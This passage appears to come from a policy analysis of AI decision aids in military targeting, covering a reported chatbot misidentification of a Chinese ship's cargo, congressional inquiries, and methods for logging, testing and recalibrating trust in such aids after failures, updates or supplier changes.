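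The evidence of an AI error is stronger in the case of the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded that spring, although it too comes from unnamed sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which commanders usually treat as reliable.

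Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The check worked, but barely in time. A rule requiring someone to compare the report with the cargo manifest before circulating it would probably have caught the error much earlier.

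Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general to investigate both incidents. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which refers to reports that AI targeting platforms "have repeatedly generated spurious outputs". That description fits the chatbot better than Maven, since the public accounts of Minab describe a false record that people put into the system. The two problems therefore need different remedies, because a more accurate model will not correct an old database.

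Congress also held a hearing on 16 September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch, a university and a governance institute. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. None of the five represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so their testimony is better evidence of outside experts' concerns than of what happened inside Central Command.

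Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN there is no single American standard for checking information produced by AI. A House bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI that supports or recommends decisions about targets and missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

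### Correcting trust after a failure

After an aid contributes to a visible disaster, officers may stop using it altogether, even where it is still better than they are. Pilots in Scielzo and Lin's simulator, where errors killed no one, adjusted their trust within minutes of good or bad advice. But one terrible error may be little evidence of how often the aid fails. An aid with a tested false alarm rate of 1% will eventually mistake a bus for a launcher. If officers then return to working alone, with a false alarm rate of 3.75% like the analysts in the invented baseline, they may cause more harm than they did with the aid.

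The opposite mistake is to call the disaster a rare event and carry on. A single failure can reveal a cause that the tests never covered, such as buses with luggage racks that resemble launch tubes. To tell whether the failure was bad luck or a new weakness, investigators need a log of what the aid advised, what the officer saw and decided, and what turned out to be true.

The log is most useful if staff compare it with outcomes all the time, not only after a disaster. Suppose tests show that 2% of the aid's labels are wrong, and staff establish the truth about 100 labels every week. They could agree to suspend the aid if six or more were wrong. If the error rate stayed at 2%, they would suspend it by chance in only about 1.5% of weeks. If the rate rose to 8%, they would have about an 82% chance of suspending it in the first week.

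The 100 labels need to include advice that officers rejected. A force usually learns more about the vehicles it strikes than about those it leaves alone, so its records will show some false strikes but few missed launchers. Staff could send a second drone to check a random sample of rejected alerts.

When the log shows a real weakness, the force should narrow the aid's permitted uses to match it. If buses with luggage racks caused the errors, officers can keep using the aid for searching and for other vehicles while testers investigate. If nobody knows the cause, the force should suspend every use in which the same error could kill someone.

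Finding the cause may be harder than it was in 2003. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that investigators could trace the logic of older automated weapons after an accident, whereas modern systems learn from data and can't be reliably predicted outside that data. Investigators may therefore have to find the weakness by experiment, for example by adding and removing luggage racks in test images. After the developer repairs the aid, testers need to try it on new cases, such as 300 different buses.

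Users then need to know what changed, in terms they can act on. A useful notice would read, "The old version mislabelled 22 of 200 buses with luggage racks, and the new one mislabelled none of 300. We have not tested it on buses at night." A notice that said only "We have improved the model" would be too vague to help an officer. The staff should also see the new version succeed and fail in a short exercise before they use it for strikes.

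Palantir's response to Minab shows why the notice matters. The company has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many it missed. If it catches 70 of every 100 outdated records, officers who now leave the job to Maven will miss the other 30. The new function could therefore strengthen the expectation that investigators reportedly blamed. Testers could measure the risk by planting 100 outdated records in a training version and counting how many the software flags and how many the staff catches.

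Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends reporting after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and having independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. Independence is valuable because the headquarters and the software supplier each have reasons to blame the other. But the findings must reach other users. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for Maven, so if a report on one command's error is kept secret, the others cannot correct their own trust in the system.

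### Updates and new suppliers

A software update invalidates part of the aid's record, because the record describes a version that officers no longer use. Even an update that improves average accuracy can introduce new errors. Suppose the old version mislabels 40 of 1,000 test vehicles. The new one corrects 25 of those errors but makes ten new ones, for a total of 25. Officers who have learned where the old version fails will now check vehicles that the new one labels correctly and trust some that it mislabels.

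Testers should therefore run both versions on the same withheld cases and examine the 35 vehicles that the versions label differently. If all ten new errors are in dust, the force can install the update and withdraw permission to use the aid in dust. If the ten have nothing in common, the staff should check all the aid's labels more closely until they have a new record of its performance.

Lowrance and colleagues recommend adding the aid's missed targets and false alarms to its training data. This is a good way to improve the model, but each retraining creates a new version, which testers can't judge using the cases it was trained on. A force that updates its aid every month will need a steady supply of new test cases. The Pentagon's goal of using new models within 30 days of their release makes this harder.

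Changing the supplier invalidates more of the record, and it can happen for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the permitted uses of Claude, not its error rate. If the Pentagon replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System with another company's model, it could keep some of the record. Separate computer-vision models label the vehicles, so their test results would still apply as long as those models and the way the screen displays their labels stayed the same. The human baseline would also remain valid.

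The record of any summaries or draft plans made with Claude would not carry over to a new model. The new model might leave out different facts, or express doubt and interpret instructions differently. An analyst who had learned to distrust Claude's estimates of enemy intent would not know whether to distrust the new model's estimates more or less. Before the change, testers could have both models summarise the same reports and compare what each omitted. The force should then approve the new model task by task, starting with tasks where a person can easily find and correct a mistake.
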